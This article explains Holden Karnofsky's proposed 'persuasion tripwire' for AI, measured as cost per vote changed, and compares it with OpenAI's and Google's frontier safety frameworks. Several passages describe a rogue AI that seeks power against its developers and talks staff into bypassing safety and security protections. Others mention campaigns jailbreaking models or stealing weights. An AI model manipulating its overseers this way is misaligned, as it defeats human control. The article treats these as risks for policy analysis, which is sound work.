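# "Professionalized persuasion": Holden Karnofsky's proposed tripwire for AI

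## Karnofsky's persuasion tripwire and the reasons for it

The persuasion tripwire is a proposed danger line for artificial intelligence (AI). An AI model crosses it by making professional persuasion, such as the television advertising or door-to-door canvassing that political campaigns buy, dramatically more effective per dollar. One measure of this is the cost per vote changed, which is the money a campaign spends divided by the number of people whose vote the spending changed. If an AI model pushed that cost far below what campaigns pay now, its developer would have to closely examine what the model was doing and might have to put strong safeguards around it.

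Holden Karnofsky, who made the proposal, co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. In 2024 he was a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) listed six AI capabilities that he thought might justify costly precautions. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, two concern cyber attacks, and one concerns AI that can do the work of AI researchers. The sixth is persuasion, a lawful trade that every democratic election involves, which makes both the danger and the remedy harder to define than they are for a pathogen.

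### If-then commitments

Karnofsky meant the persuasion tripwire to be one half of an *if-then commitment*. In such a commitment, a developer promises to apply a matching set of risk mitigations, Y, to any model with some dangerous capability, X, and to delay building or releasing the model if the mitigations are not ready. Risk mitigations are safeguards such as secure storage of the model or reliable refusal of harmful requests.

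He had explained the form three months earlier, in a primer that the Carnegie Endowment published in September 2024, using chemical and biological weapons as his example. In that example, capability X is the ability to coach a malicious person through producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon, with a substantial chance of success. Karnofsky had in mind someone with a college education, no relevant expertise, and perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend, and by a substantial chance he meant above 10 percent.

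The first mitigation is to release the model only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get the advice out of it. The second is to guard the *model weights*, the numbers that make up the trained model, so well that terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain them. Anyone who has the weights can undo the training that makes the model refuse. A developer that cannot do both should neither deploy the model nor keep a copy of it.

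People who disagree about the future can sign the same promise, which is part of its appeal. Someone who expects the capability next year expects the safeguards to follow soon after, while someone who thinks it will never arrive expects the promise to require little beyond some testing. By December 2024, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had published fairly detailed voluntary frameworks along these lines, and sixteen companies had announced plans for similar ones. Karnofsky did not think voluntary promises would be enough in the long run. He hoped companies would find out which commitments worked in practice so that regulators could enforce them.

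The September primer mentions persuasion only once, in a list of other risks that companies had named in their own policies. The December paper is the follow-up Karnofsky promised in the primer, with criteria for choosing among such risks and a set of candidates.

### What makes a good tripwire

A *tripwire capability*, or tripwire, is the capability X in an if-then commitment. When Karnofsky wrote, nearly all existing tripwires came from AI companies, which had not explained how they arrived at them. He did not blame the companies, since they had chosen to move quickly. But the wording was often vague. OpenAI's framework, for instance, referred to a model that gives "meaningfully improved assistance" to someone making a weapon, and two testers could easily disagree about what that means.

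Loose wording in a tripwire does little harm while models are weak, because a model that cannot answer basic questions about pathogens is far from the tripwire on any reading. Once models pass the easy tests, those tests can't show whether a model is safe or dangerous, and someone has to decide what a harder test would look like.

Karnofsky's answer is the *limit eval* (short for "evaluation"), the hardest test of a capability that anyone could in principle run within a year or so. For weapons, it might be a trial in which the AI model guides an amateur through an entire harmless task as difficult as making the weapon. Such a trial is slow and expensive, so he wanted it mainly as a backstop and as a target for the designers of cheaper tests. If a model fails a cheap test of a skill that the limit eval requires, it would presumably fail the limit eval too, and the developer can stop there.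 A model that passes the limit eval might still be unable to do much harm outside the laboratory, but nobody would have a practical way left to show this. Karnofsky argued that the developer should then assume a strong possibility that the model has the capability and act accordingly.

He chose his six tripwires by five criteria:

1. The tripwire connects to a plausible threat. A model with the capability, widely deployed without special safeguards, would add a risk to society beyond those it already faces.
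2. Cutting the risk to a low level could take challenging mitigations. If a quick and cheap fix exists, the developer can simply apply it and has no need of an elaborate commitment.
3. Without those mitigations the potential damage is very high. As a guide, Karnofsky looked for a nontrivial likelihood of a catastrophe costing society more than $100 billion, or a substantial likelihood of one costing more than $10 billion, or both.
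4. The description of the tripwire is good enough to guide the design of a limit eval.
5. The capability might emerge relatively soon.

The damage criterion rules out the most candidates. Its round figures rest on a cost-benefit test. Mitigations should prevent more expected damage than they cost, and the cost includes whatever good the model would have done if the developer had not delayed or restricted it. For scale, Karnofsky cited the trillions of dollars in output lost to the COVID-19 pandemic and an estimate of $10 billion for the 2017 NotPetya ransomware attack, which matches his lower figure. The damage also has to stay high after people have reacted. He thought AI that is very good at fraud might not qualify, because banks would respond to the first losses by spending more on fraud detection. He found the damage from persuasion difficult to quantify, and claimed only that the harm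 of systematically manipulating an election, together with the greater harms that might follow from stronger persuasion, was "at least plausibly sufficient" to put persuasion on the list.

To satisfy the last criterion, Karnofsky mostly chose capabilities that some humans already have and that a person could use remotely through a computer. A chatbot that argues with voters meets the second condition. The persuasion tripwire fits the first less clearly, because it concerns AI that achieves far more than professionals do for the same money. He allowed exceptions to the first condition where he could quantify the capability and sketch a way to measure it, as he roughly did for persuasion.

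### The wording of the tripwire

In the main text of the December paper, Karnofsky defines the persuasion tripwire as "AI capable of dramatically increasing the cost-effectiveness of professionalized persuasion". He measures cost-effectiveness by the effect per dollar spent, such as "the number of people changing their views or taking some specific action". He suggests this might happen through interactive chat that is much more cost-effective than traditional advertising.

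Karnofsky uses *professionalized persuasion* to mean persuasion as professionals practise it, such as television advertising and canvassing. A model that merely out-argues the average person in a chat window therefore does not meet the standard. The definition also takes cost into account. If a chatbot changes as many minds per conversation as a good canvasser at a tenth of the cost, its effect per dollar is ten times as large, even though it is no more persuasive. A model that is remarkably persuasive in conversation could still fall short if getting voters to sit down and talk to it is expensive enough.

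Karnofsky's introduction words the tripwire a little differently from the main text. Its example of an effect is the number of people "changing their vote from one candidate to another" or taking some other specific action related to changing views. The definition in the main text requires only a changed view and does not mention votes.

A model could cross the line under one wording and fall well short under the other. Karnofsky drew the distinction in an interview recorded in July 2025, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. He said that many studies find very large effects on the views people report, and attributed much of this to researchers asking about subjects that participants had never thought about, did not care about and were not acting on. The effects on how people vote, he said, are tiny. On that reasoning, the wording that mentions votes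 is much stricter. It is also probably closer to what he was worried about, since two of the three risks he attached to the tripwire concern political power. The test he sketched does not settle which wording to use, because it would compare either people's reported positions or their planned votes.

### Why he measured cost-effectiveness

"Persuasion" has many meanings in discussions of AI risk. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Karnofsky said he had heard people use the word for cybercrime, AI that sabotages a company's research, and the idea that a clever enough machine could talk anybody into doing anything. He himself was very worried about AI companions that form close relationships with people and then turn them into allies. A tripwire covering all of these would be very hard to test.

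Karnofsky therefore chose a part of the subject where he could see how a test would work. When he wrote, many people were worried about persuasion, manipulation and misinformation, but few people had worked out an evaluation and tied it to a particular risk. Political campaigning was an exception, partly because it has a human baseline. Researchers have long measured how far television advertisements and canvassing shift voters' choices, and their results can be used to estimate roughly what a campaign pays for each vote it changes. A tester can then ask persuasion experts to use AI to change votes for less money. Josh Kalla, a Yale professor who works on evaluations of political persuasion, commented on this part of the paper before Karnofsky published it.

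The baseline matters because of the fourth criterion. Dollars per vote has a natural unit and zero point, which "strong persuasive ability" lacks, and existing campaigns provide the figure that AI would have to improve on. Finding that AI has not changed the cost per vote would also be a definite result.

Karnofsky partly met the obvious worry about choosing a danger to watch because it is easy to measure. He said the measure also had "some potential" to be informative about more speculative risks. If AI begins to outperform an industry that has spent heavily for decades on changing people's minds, this would be some evidence that persuasion has more room for improvement than the record of human campaigns suggests.

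### The three risks

The first risk is that AI could give an advantage to campaigns that break AI companies' rules. When Karnofsky wrote, both OpenAI and Anthropic prohibited political persuasion in their usage policies. Some campaigns would comply, but others might *jailbreak* the model (use patterns of dialogue that lead it to break its own rules) or steal the weights and run the model themselves. They gain little from this while AI adds little to a campaign. Once AI greatly lowers the cost of changing a vote, however, they have a tool that their more scrupulous opponents lack, and Karnofsky thought this asymmetry could systematically affect elections in democracies worldwide.

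A prohibition on AI persuasion is unusual because the prohibition itself causes part of the harm. Safeguards against biological weapons help with every person they stop, even if a few others get through. But if safeguards against persuasion stop only the honest campaigns, an election may be less fair than if they had stopped nobody.

The second risk comes from the obvious fix for the first. If developers allowed everyone to use their models for political persuasion, the rule-breakers would lose their special advantage. But Karnofsky thought this could make it significantly easier to convert wealth, or access to computing power, into political power. Rich campaigns can already buy advertising, but each dollar wins few votes. If each dollar won many more, a given funding gap between two candidates would matter more at the polls. Anyone who controls enough computing power to run persuasive models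 at scale might also benefit, including the AI companies.

His third risk has little to do with the votes themselves. Karnofsky treated a large improvement on the state of the art in professional persuasion as a general warning sign that *extreme* persuasion capabilities might be on the way. He was concerned about rogue AI, a term he took from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio for AI models that seek power against their developers' intentions. A rogue AI with strong powers of persuasion might talk a developer's employees into bypassing the company's safety and security protections, and might manipulate large numbers of users. Karnofsky said nobody knew whether such capabilities would ever emerge, but the tripwire would help show when the risk was rising.

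The measure is fairly loosely connected to this last danger. Changing many strangers' minds cheaply is a different task from persuading one engineer over several weeks, using knowledge of their doubts and grievances, and a model could conceivably be good at one and poor at the other. A jump in cost-effectiveness would be a reason to look for the more alarming ability, but a flat result would be weaker evidence that the ability was absent.

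### Two opposite responses

In the weapons example, a developer knows in advance that the "then" part requires it to reliably keep users from getting the advice and to keep thieves from getting the weights. The persuasion tripwire has no such fixed consequence, but Karnofsky proposed that hitting it could trigger a more intensive review of the model's persuasive abilities and their likely effects. Reviewers would examine how much the model amplifies professional persuasion, whether it systematically favours some points of view over others, and whether it persuades with true information, false claims, or known facts presented in a new light.

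After that, the reviewers might or might not conclude that the developer should restrict the capability. If they did, the protections would have to be very strong, because a restriction that binds only some users recreates the first risk. The developer would have to stop fairly determined state actors from stealing the weights or jailbreaking the model. If there were a real prospect of a rogue AI persuading employees to help it, the precautions might have to be even stronger, because the people who run the safeguards would be targets.

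In other cases, Karnofsky wrote, the best mitigation might be "simply to widely allow the use of an AI model for persuasion", so that people willing to break the rules gain no edge. He did not say which findings should lead to which response. Presumably, wide permission is easier to justify for a model that persuades mainly with accurate information, and equally well for every party, than for one that relies on falsehoods or helps one side more. But permission would not address the second risk or the threat from a rogue AI, which would not follow a usage policy anyway.

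His treatment of cyber attacks is somewhat open in the same way. He also suggested that developers assess a model's cyber capabilities before releasing it widely, since the same skills can serve attackers and defenders. The two possible outcomes are further apart for persuasion, because the restrictive response requires security that can hold off a foreign intelligence service, which takes a long time to build, while permission takes hardly any preparation. Karnofsky designed if-then commitments for safeguards that need work well in advance, so a developer that takes the persuasion tripwire seriously would probably have to prepare for the restrictive response and accept that it may not be needed.

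### A sketch, and its author's position

Karnofsky called the paper a sketch. He offered basic reasoning for each tripwire without extensive evidence, left significant possible objections unanswered, and acknowledged that further analysis might undermine the case for any of the six. He had drawn up the list by talking with company teams, the American and British AI safety institutes, and subject experts, and then working out rough estimates of damage with collaborators. None of the underlying threat analyses had yet been published as an in-depth report. He argued that AI companies should commit to safeguards without waiting for careful cost-benefit studies, since they were not waiting for such studies before building larger systems.

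Karnofsky also had a personal interest, which he disclosed. His wife is the president of Anthropic, and through her he had financial exposure to both Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the companies his tripwires were meant to govern. It is hard to say which way this would push him, because strict tripwires cost both Anthropic and its competitors money.

Karnofsky, who had proposed tripwires while at a think tank, joined Anthropic around the beginning of 2025. By the time of the 80,000 Hours interview that July, much of his work concerned the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its own set of if-then commitments. He was helping to write Anthropic's tripwires and leading its work on which threats from advanced AI to plan for.

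By then he was less worried about persuasion, or at least he said so more bluntly. He considered the general idea of AI persuading strangers an overrated risk. He argued that adding a million scientists to a field would speed it up, but adding a million persuasion experts to a campaign would not do very much, since even well-funded efforts to change votes find little that works beyond stressing the issues on which voters already agree with the candidate. He did not rule out that AI could do better, but he thought work on political persuasion evals, including Kalla's, left people "reasonably well positioned" to get an early warning if it did.

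## Objections to the tripwire, and what companies and regulators chose instead

### Whether the damage is large enough

Of Karnofsky's five criteria, damage is the hardest for persuasion to meet. He was looking for catastrophes that would cost society more than $10 billion, but he could offer no figure for a manipulated election. A critic could strongly object that the criterion exists to keep the list short, which it can't do if a harm qualifies by being "plausibly" large. And if banks would adapt to AI-assisted fraud, as Karnofsky thought, then voters, journalists and rival campaigns would presumably adapt to AI persuasion too.

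One reply is that a harm may be enormous even if no one can put a dollar figure on it. A government that spends $1 trillion a year loses $10 billion if it wastes an extra 1 percent for a single year, and persuasion on a national scale could put such a government in office. But a different winner is not in itself a loss to society, since the other candidate might have governed better or worse, and people will disagree about which. Nearly everyone, though, loses confidence that the count reflects what voters wanted. Karnofsky named this harm, damage to the "perceived and actual legitimacy" of the democratic process, and it is very hard to express in dollars.

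Karnofsky also found the damage from state-level cyber operations hard to estimate. He gave the example of the theft of records from the US Office of Personnel Management, whose most important effect was arguably on American covert operations in China. To estimate risks in general, he suggested panels of forecasters and explicit models like those economists use for the social cost of carbon. Until somebody uses these methods for elections, the objection mostly succeeds, because Karnofsky excused persuasion from the criterion without showing that it passes. This matters little while hitting the tripwire leads only to a review, which is a fairly small burden, but it matters a good deal if the reviewers then ask for security that can stop a foreign intelligence service.

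### Harm that builds up slowly

Another objection draws on Karnofsky's own September 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, in which he wrote that if-then commitments suit risks that developers can feasibly prevent. Where harm builds up over many small incidents, he thought it might be better to watch for problems and respond to them. He did not apply this to persuasion, but it seems to fit. An AI persuasion campaign would consist of millions of conversations, few of which would alarm anyone, and the catastrophe might happen gradually rather than on a particular day.

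Elections are the best answer to this, because they turn many small incidents into one event. Fifty thousand changed votes have no effect until polling day, and then they may decide who governs for the next four or five years. Reacting afterwards is difficult, because the next national election is usually years away and a court is unlikely to annul the result on the grounds that voters heard persuasive arguments. Chatbot conversations are also private, unlike television advertisements, so the extent of the persuasion might never become clear.

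An if-then commitment also depends on spotting the capability early, and a tester can find out before release how cheaply a model changes votes, even if the consequences would take years to appear. So the objection fails for close elections. It is stronger for slower changes, such as a drift in public opinion over a decade or a growing distrust of everything people read, where the primer's advice to watch and react still looks right.

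### Cheap persuasion and powerful persuasion

Karnofsky hoped the tripwire would also warn of extreme persuasion, such as a rogue AI talking a developer's staff into switching off its safeguards. But persuasion can become cheaper without becoming more powerful. Suppose a canvasser's conversation costs $30 and changes one vote in a hundred, so each changed vote costs $3,000. If a chatbot's conversation costs 30 cents and changes one vote in a thousand, each changed vote costs $300. The chatbot is a tenth as persuasive but ten times as cost-effective. If computing kept getting cheaper, a model could trigger the tripwire without getting any better at persuading a resistant individual.

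Conversely, a model that could wear down a reluctant engineer might need so much computing power that the cost per vote would not change.

Karnofsky left some capabilities off his list because another tripwire looked like a good early warning of them. The persuasion tripwire is supposed to give early warning of extreme persuasion, but it can do so only if an AI with one ability tends to have the other. Persuading an engineer does not require the ability to change strangers' votes at a low price.

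Testers could partly fix this by reporting the effect of each conversation separately from its cost. Only a growing effect, not a falling cost, would then count as a warning. Karnofsky's proposed review might well separate the two, since the reviewers would ask how a model amplifies persuasion. But the review would begin only after the cost per vote had changed, which is too late for the engineer.

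This objection succeeds against the tripwire as a warning about rogue AI, but it does not affect the risks to elections. A campaign that pays a tenth as much for each vote has the same advantage whether the saving came from more persuasive AI or cheaper chips.

### Competition between campaigns

If every campaign can use the same model, their efforts may largely cancel out. Rival campaigns already spend heavily to counter each other, and making both sides ten times as effective might not change the result.

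Whether this works depends on money and access. Take two campaigns with budgets of $12 million and $10 million, and suppose that each changed vote costs $1,000. The richer campaign changes 12,000 votes and the poorer one 10,000, so the richer campaign comes out 2,000 ahead. If AI cuts the price to $100 for both, it comes out 20,000 ahead. Only equal budgets cancel completely. Otherwise the richer side's lead grows in proportion as the price falls, which is Karnofsky's worry about converting wealth into political power. (The example exaggerates somewhat, because the price would rise as each side ran out of persuadable voters.)

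Now suppose the richer campaign obeys an AI company's ban on political persuasion and the poorer one breaks it. The poorer campaign changes 100,000 votes, while the richer one still changes 12,000. The effects do not cancel out, and the ban helps the campaign that breaks it.

The objection holds when both sides have similar money and access. Karnofsky used much the same reasoning when he suggested that wide permission might sometimes be the best mitigation. But the objection fails when one side has more money or better access, as in a local race or ballot measure where the other side has little or no money. It also assumes that the model argues equally well for every view. If it argues better for some, two campaigns that pay the same price will not get equally good help.

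### What the measure leaves out

The tripwire concerns the persuasion that campaigns buy, so it leaves out fraud, chatbots that win people's trust over months, and the manipulation of a few people in important positions. These omissions are not minor, since by July 2025 Karnofsky was very worried about AI companions and thought the danger of AI persuading strangers, which the tripwire does measure, was overrated.

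Karnofsky's defence is that he began with politics because it offered the most concrete test, and he listed further tripwires for persuasion outside politics as a possibility. His definition could also be extended somewhat, since it counts people "taking some specific action" as well as people changing their views. A tester could measure the cost of getting an employee to give up a password, much as companies already test their staff with fake phishing emails. Persuasion through long relationships would be harder to measure, because the test would take months and an experimenter would have to make people emotionally dependent on a chatbot to see what it could talk them into.

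The omissions are a reason to supplement the tripwire with other tests, not to abandon it, since developers can measure more than one danger. A developer that tested only the cost per vote could release a very manipulative AI companion without noticing the problem.

### OpenAI stops tracking persuasion

OpenAI once had a persuasion tripwire. Its first safety framework, the 2023 *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, listed persuasion as one of four tracked risk categories, along with cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI rated models in each category on a scale from "low" to "critical". It promised to deploy only models that rated "medium" or lower once safeguards were in place, and to stop developing any model that still rated "critical".

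The next version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dropped persuasion as a tracked category in April 2025. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reports that recent models had already reached "medium" on persuasion, the highest rating at which the old rules allowed a release. OpenAI therefore stopped tracking persuasion when the next rating up would have blocked a release, though this does not show that it dropped the category for that reason.

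Under the new version, OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It wrote that persuasion risks did not fit the criteria, and that many of them needed solutions "at a systemic or societal level". It did not say which criterion persuasion failed to meet.

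Much cheaper persuasion could probably qualify as a net new harm, meaning one that nobody could previously have caused at that scale, or "for that cost", without frontier AI (the most advanced models). In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz could find only one technical explanation for excluding persuasion, the requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable. He accepted the idea behind this requirement, since society can cope with some harms after they start, but objected that persuasion might be impossible to stop or undo once it was under way.

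That is a good reply to the requirement, but he may have answered the wrong one. OpenAI's explanation refers to its "specific definition of severe harms", which suggests that persuasion also did not meet the severity requirement. OpenAI's threshold for severity is higher than Karnofsky's, and the argument about damage was already the weakest part of his case.

OpenAI also left persuasion out of its new research categories, which are for risks that fall short of the five tests but still need work. It moved nuclear weapons there. The research categories do cover parts of Karnofsky's worry about rogue AI. The one on long-range autonomy includes "successful social engineering attacks" (tricking people into giving access or information), and another on undermining safeguards includes deception.

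OpenAI relies on rules about use instead of a threshold. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced the change, lists OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave; restrictions on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying; and investigations of misuse such as covert influence operations. OpenAI also supported state bills in Florida and California on content provenance (records of where a piece of media came from). Shyam Krishna, who leads AI policy research at RAND Europe, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators.

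Anthropic had a similar ban in December 2024. The passage Karnofsky quoted from its Responsible Scaling Policy refers to catastrophic harm in general, with biological weapons as the first area of effort.

A ban on political use applies regardless of a model's capability, so the company doesn't need to measure persuasion or set a baseline. It can close the accounts of users who break the ban. This simple approach may be enough while models add little to a campaign. But Karnofsky worried that honest campaigns would obey such a ban while dishonest ones kept using the models. A company that has stopped measuring persuasion will find it hard to tell when its ban has started to give rule-breakers a serious advantage.

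### Google's manipulation threshold

Five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion, Google instead added a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation to its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025). Google uses such levels much as Karnofsky uses tripwires. A model reaches this one if talking with it can "systematically and substantially" change what people believe and do in certain high-stakes situations, and if additional harm on a severe scale could reasonably be expected to follow. In the announcement, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) tied the new level to Google DeepMind's earlier research on how generative AI manipulates people.

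Google's definition includes no price and no figure for what counts as a substantial change in belief. It also uses a different baseline. Google asks how much harm a model adds compared with a world without generative AI, while Karnofsky compares AI with what professional campaigns achieve for the same money. Google's version covers more, because a high-stakes context need not be an election and a few conversations with the right people might be enough to meet the definition. Karnofsky's is much easier to check from outside, since two testers with the same data should arrive at roughly the same cost per vote but could argue for a long time about whether a change in belief was substantial.

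Google DeepMind (2026) has since described a study design that gives some idea of what it measures. Researchers record participants' attitudes, then randomly assign participants to a condition without AI or to one of two kinds of AI steering, called explicit and non-explicit. Afterwards they measure attitudes again and test behaviour. The design covers efficacy (whether the manipulation works) and propensity (how readily the model manipulates). Karnofsky's measure has no counterpart to propensity, which matters most for a model that manipulates people without being asked.

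Google defines the consequences more clearly than Karnofsky does. When a model reaches an alert threshold set below the critical level, Google assesses how close the model is to that level and draws up a response. If a model reaches the critical level, Google must approve a *safety case*, a reasoned argument that safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level, before releasing the model outside the company.

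Google also recommends a level of protection for the model weights, and in 2025 it chose level 2 for manipulation on a scale from the research organisation RAND. In April 2026, an updated *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) raised this to "2+", which adds defences against insiders and well-resourced attackers who do not work for a state. The update made the same change for CBRN weapons and cyber attacks, so the increase does not reflect greater concern about manipulation in particular.

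Google recommends less security than the protection against state actors that Karnofsky had in mind for extreme persuasion, for reasons similar to the objection about slow harms. Google argues that manipulation does its damage at "lower velocity" and that society can defend itself, so very costly security is not worth the loss of innovation. This argument is reasonable if people notice the manipulation in time, but it is less convincing in the last weeks of a close election, when they may not.

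Google still calls the manipulation level exploratory in its 2026 version. That update added a lower tier of "tracked" levels to catch less extreme risks sooner, but Google did not set one for manipulation. Google may also accept weaker safeguards where another company's public model is just as capable and less well protected, because Google's release would then add little risk. It says its security recommendations will have limited social value unless the whole industry follows them, which is the same problem Karnofsky had with campaigns.

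### The European code and OpenAI's 2026 framework

European rules have since led OpenAI to return to the subject. The EU's voluntary 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI helps developers show they comply with the EU's AI Act. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wrote a sample safety framework based mainly on the Code, with harmful manipulation as one of its four primary risk categories.

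The same category appears in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to explain how the company meets the Code and a California law on frontier AI. OpenAI describes harmful manipulation there as the "strategic distortion of human behavior", and includes election interference and influence operations. The risks the document covers include a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, a far lower threshold than the hundreds of billions of dollars in the company's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI (2026) still said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation for managing the most serious risks, so persuasion returned to a document about legal duties but not to the company's main list of dangers.

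OpenAI describes three tiers of capability each for cyber attacks, CBRN weapons and loss of control, and none for manipulation. For those three categories it estimates the probability and severity of harm, but it says its approach to manipulation is at an early stage. It therefore states no baseline for manipulation, and no level of persuasive ability at which a particular safeguard becomes necessary. OpenAI's general rule against deploying a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable still applies, but without a tier it is hard to say what would make the risk from manipulation unacceptable.

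OpenAI prefers to monitor its models after release, and argues that this may deal with influence operations better than testing beforehand. Monitoring can detect what real campaigns do, which no laboratory test will fully predict, and it is close to what Karnofsky recommended for harms that build up slowly. But OpenAI can monitor only the use of its own services. It could not see a campaign that had stolen a model's weights and was running them on its own computers, or one that was using another developer's model. Even when OpenAI detects a campaign using a chatbot, it may not learn how many votes the campaign is changing or what each one costs.

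## How cost per vote changed is calculated

Karnofsky sketched an experiment to measure the cost per vote changed, as the limit eval for persuasion. A tester first estimates what campaigns now spend per vote changed in a given election or ballot measure. An expert in persuasion then builds the best AI-based strategy they can for the same contest. Karnofsky's example is a chatbot that learns enough about each voter to pick the comments and anecdotes most likely to move them. Finally, the tester recruits volunteers, randomly assigns them to the AI strategy, a traditional method or a control group, and asks how they plan to vote.

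Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so any difference between the AI group and the control group, beyond what chance would produce, is the *treatment effect* of the AI strategy. The tester divides this effect by the money spent and compares the result with the best that traditional methods achieve.

The result depends heavily on how hard the expert works. An expert who writes one set of instructions in an afternoon and finds that they change no votes has shown only that those instructions fail. A campaign trying to win an election would try fifty more. Weak effort therefore makes a model look safer than it is, and no one could detect the mistake from the data. This is why Karnofsky wanted experts who would work hard to get the model as close to the tripwire as they could.

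Josh Kalla, who had commented on Karnofsky's draft, later helped run a test of this kind with a grant from Open Philanthropy. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) based their chatbot's instructions largely on training materials from earlier experiments with persuasive conversations, including door-to-door canvassing. They then ran four pilot studies and read the transcripts to check whether the chatbot followed its instructions. This was a respectable effort, but a presidential campaign could afford to do far more.

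### The formula

The calculation itself is one division:

cost per vote changed = cost per person reached ÷ treatment effect

The treatment effect here is a net share of the people reached. If a message wins over three people in 100 and drives one away, the effect is 2 percentage points, entered as 0.02. For a chatbot, the cost per person reached is the *exposure cost* (the cost of getting one person into the conversation) plus the cost of computing.

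All the figures in this table are invented.

| Method | Cost per person reached | Votes changed per 100 people | Cost per vote changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advert | $1.00 | 1 | $100.00 |
| Chat, if people come for free | $0.02 | 4 | $0.50 |
| Chat, if each person costs $2 to recruit | $2.02 | 4 | $50.50 |
| The same chat, if half the effect fades before election day | $2.02 | 2 | $101.00 |

The last three rows use the same model and conversations, but the cost per vote differs by a factor of about 200, mostly because of recruitment. Free computing would lower the third figure only from $50.50 to $50. The comparison in the last row is slightly biased against the chatbot, because the advert's effect would probably fade too.

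Computing is also a small part of real costs. Chen and colleagues paid about 5 cents per conversation for computing, while the total cost, including recruitment, was $2.39 to $3.68. Cheaper chips alone could therefore hardly trigger the tripwire for a chatbot whose operator has to pay to find an audience. Free access to an audience could trigger it, and a company whose chatbot already has millions of users has that access.

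The estimated cost also depends on when persuasion is measured, because the effect fades. In one survey experiment, a chatbot and a video each raised support for a policy by about 13 points immediately, and about 5 points of that remained five weeks later. Measuring only on the first day would have put the cost per person persuaded at less than half of the five-week figure.

### The persuasion rate

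Economists often report a different number. DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2009), in *Persuasion*, a review of field evidence, use the *persuasion rate*, which is the percentage of people who change their behaviour among those who receive a message and are not already doing what it asks. The formula is

f = 100 × (yT − yC) ÷ (eT − eC) × 1 ÷ (1 − y0)

where T is the treatment group and C the control group, y is the share of a group that does what the persuader wants, e is the share that received the message, and y0 is the share that would have done it without any message.

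Their example is a mailing that urges people to vote and raises turnout in the treatment group by only 1 percentage point. If 10 percent of the group received the mailing, and 80 percent would have voted anyway, the persuasion rate is 0.01 ÷ (0.1 × 0.2), or 50 percent. This means the mailing persuaded half of the recipients who would not otherwise have voted.

The raw treatment effect of 1 point depends on how persuasive a message is, how many people got it and how many needed persuading. The persuasion rate adjusts for the last two, which makes it better for comparing messages across different populations. But it shouldn't be used for a budget, because a campaign also pays to reach people who already agree. Suppose each delivered mailing costs $1. Since 10 recipients in 100 change their behaviour, each extra voter costs $10. Putting the persuasion rate into the cost formula would give $2,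 which a campaign could achieve only if it knew in advance who already agreed and didn't mail them. AI might lower costs by getting better at identifying these people, even if its arguments did not improve.

### What campaigns pay now

Some of the best evidence on canvassing concerns turnout, because American public records show who voted. Alan Gerber and Donald Green randomly assigned messages to 29,380 voters before a 1998 election in New Haven. According to DellaVigna and Gentzkow, canvassing raised turnout from 44.8 to 47.2 percent, although canvassers reached only 27 percent of their assigned households. They put the persuasion rate at 15.6 percent for canvassing and 1 percent for mailings with the same content. The turnout and contact figures imply about one extra voter for every eleven contacts. If each contact cost $30, an invented price that includes time at doors where nobody answers,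 an extra voter would cost about $340.

Getting an extra supporter to the polls doesn't count as changing a vote. It adds one vote to a candidate's lead, while winning a voter over from the opponent adds two, because the opponent also loses one. Turnout may still be the cheaper way to increase the lead.

Changing people's choice of candidate is much harder. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combined 40 existing field experiments with nine new ones and concluded that the best estimate of the effect of campaign contact and advertising on choices in American general elections is zero. Kalla and Broockman think that voters close to election day have already heard the arguments they care about and mostly follow their party. In the existing experiments where contact came within two months of a general election, the average effect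 was 0.13 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.29 to 0.55. They found clearer effects where voters had no party label to go by, including an average of 3.2 points in ballot measures. They had little evidence on television and online advertising, where much of the money goes.

The human baseline also improves with effort. In a summary of the work for campaigners, Kalla and Broockman (2017) describe how the canvassing group Working America used early experiments to find persuadable voters. In one state, this produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations in the presidential race than targeting based on polls and intuition, though their main article warns that exceptions like this could be statistical flukes. A fair test would therefore put as much effort into the traditional method as into the AI strategy. Otherwise, part of the AI's apparent advantage would come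 from the extra effort spent tuning it.

Chen and colleagues' dollar figure for traditional campaigning depends heavily on judgement. They began with the lasting 5-point effect of a video in their survey. But they had told participants to pay careful attention to the video, so they asked 12 academics and campaign practitioners how much of the effect would survive if the video ran as an unskippable YouTube advert. The median answer was 14 percent and the lowest was 1 percent. They used the lowest, partly because experts tend to overestimate persuasion, and this reduced the effect to 0.05 points. Practitioners told them that 1,000 viewings cost $50 in the 2024 election, which works out to $100 per person persuaded.

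With the median answer, the same calculation gives about $7 per vote changed. Google's own price range of $2.70 to $8.10 per 1,000 viewings would lower it further. The team's estimate for chatbots, $48 to $74, is roughly half the traditional cost if 1 percent is assumed, but seven to ten times that cost if the median answer is used. The choice of 1 percent is defensible given what Kalla and Broockman found, but the result of the comparison depends mostly on it.

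### A baseline close to zero

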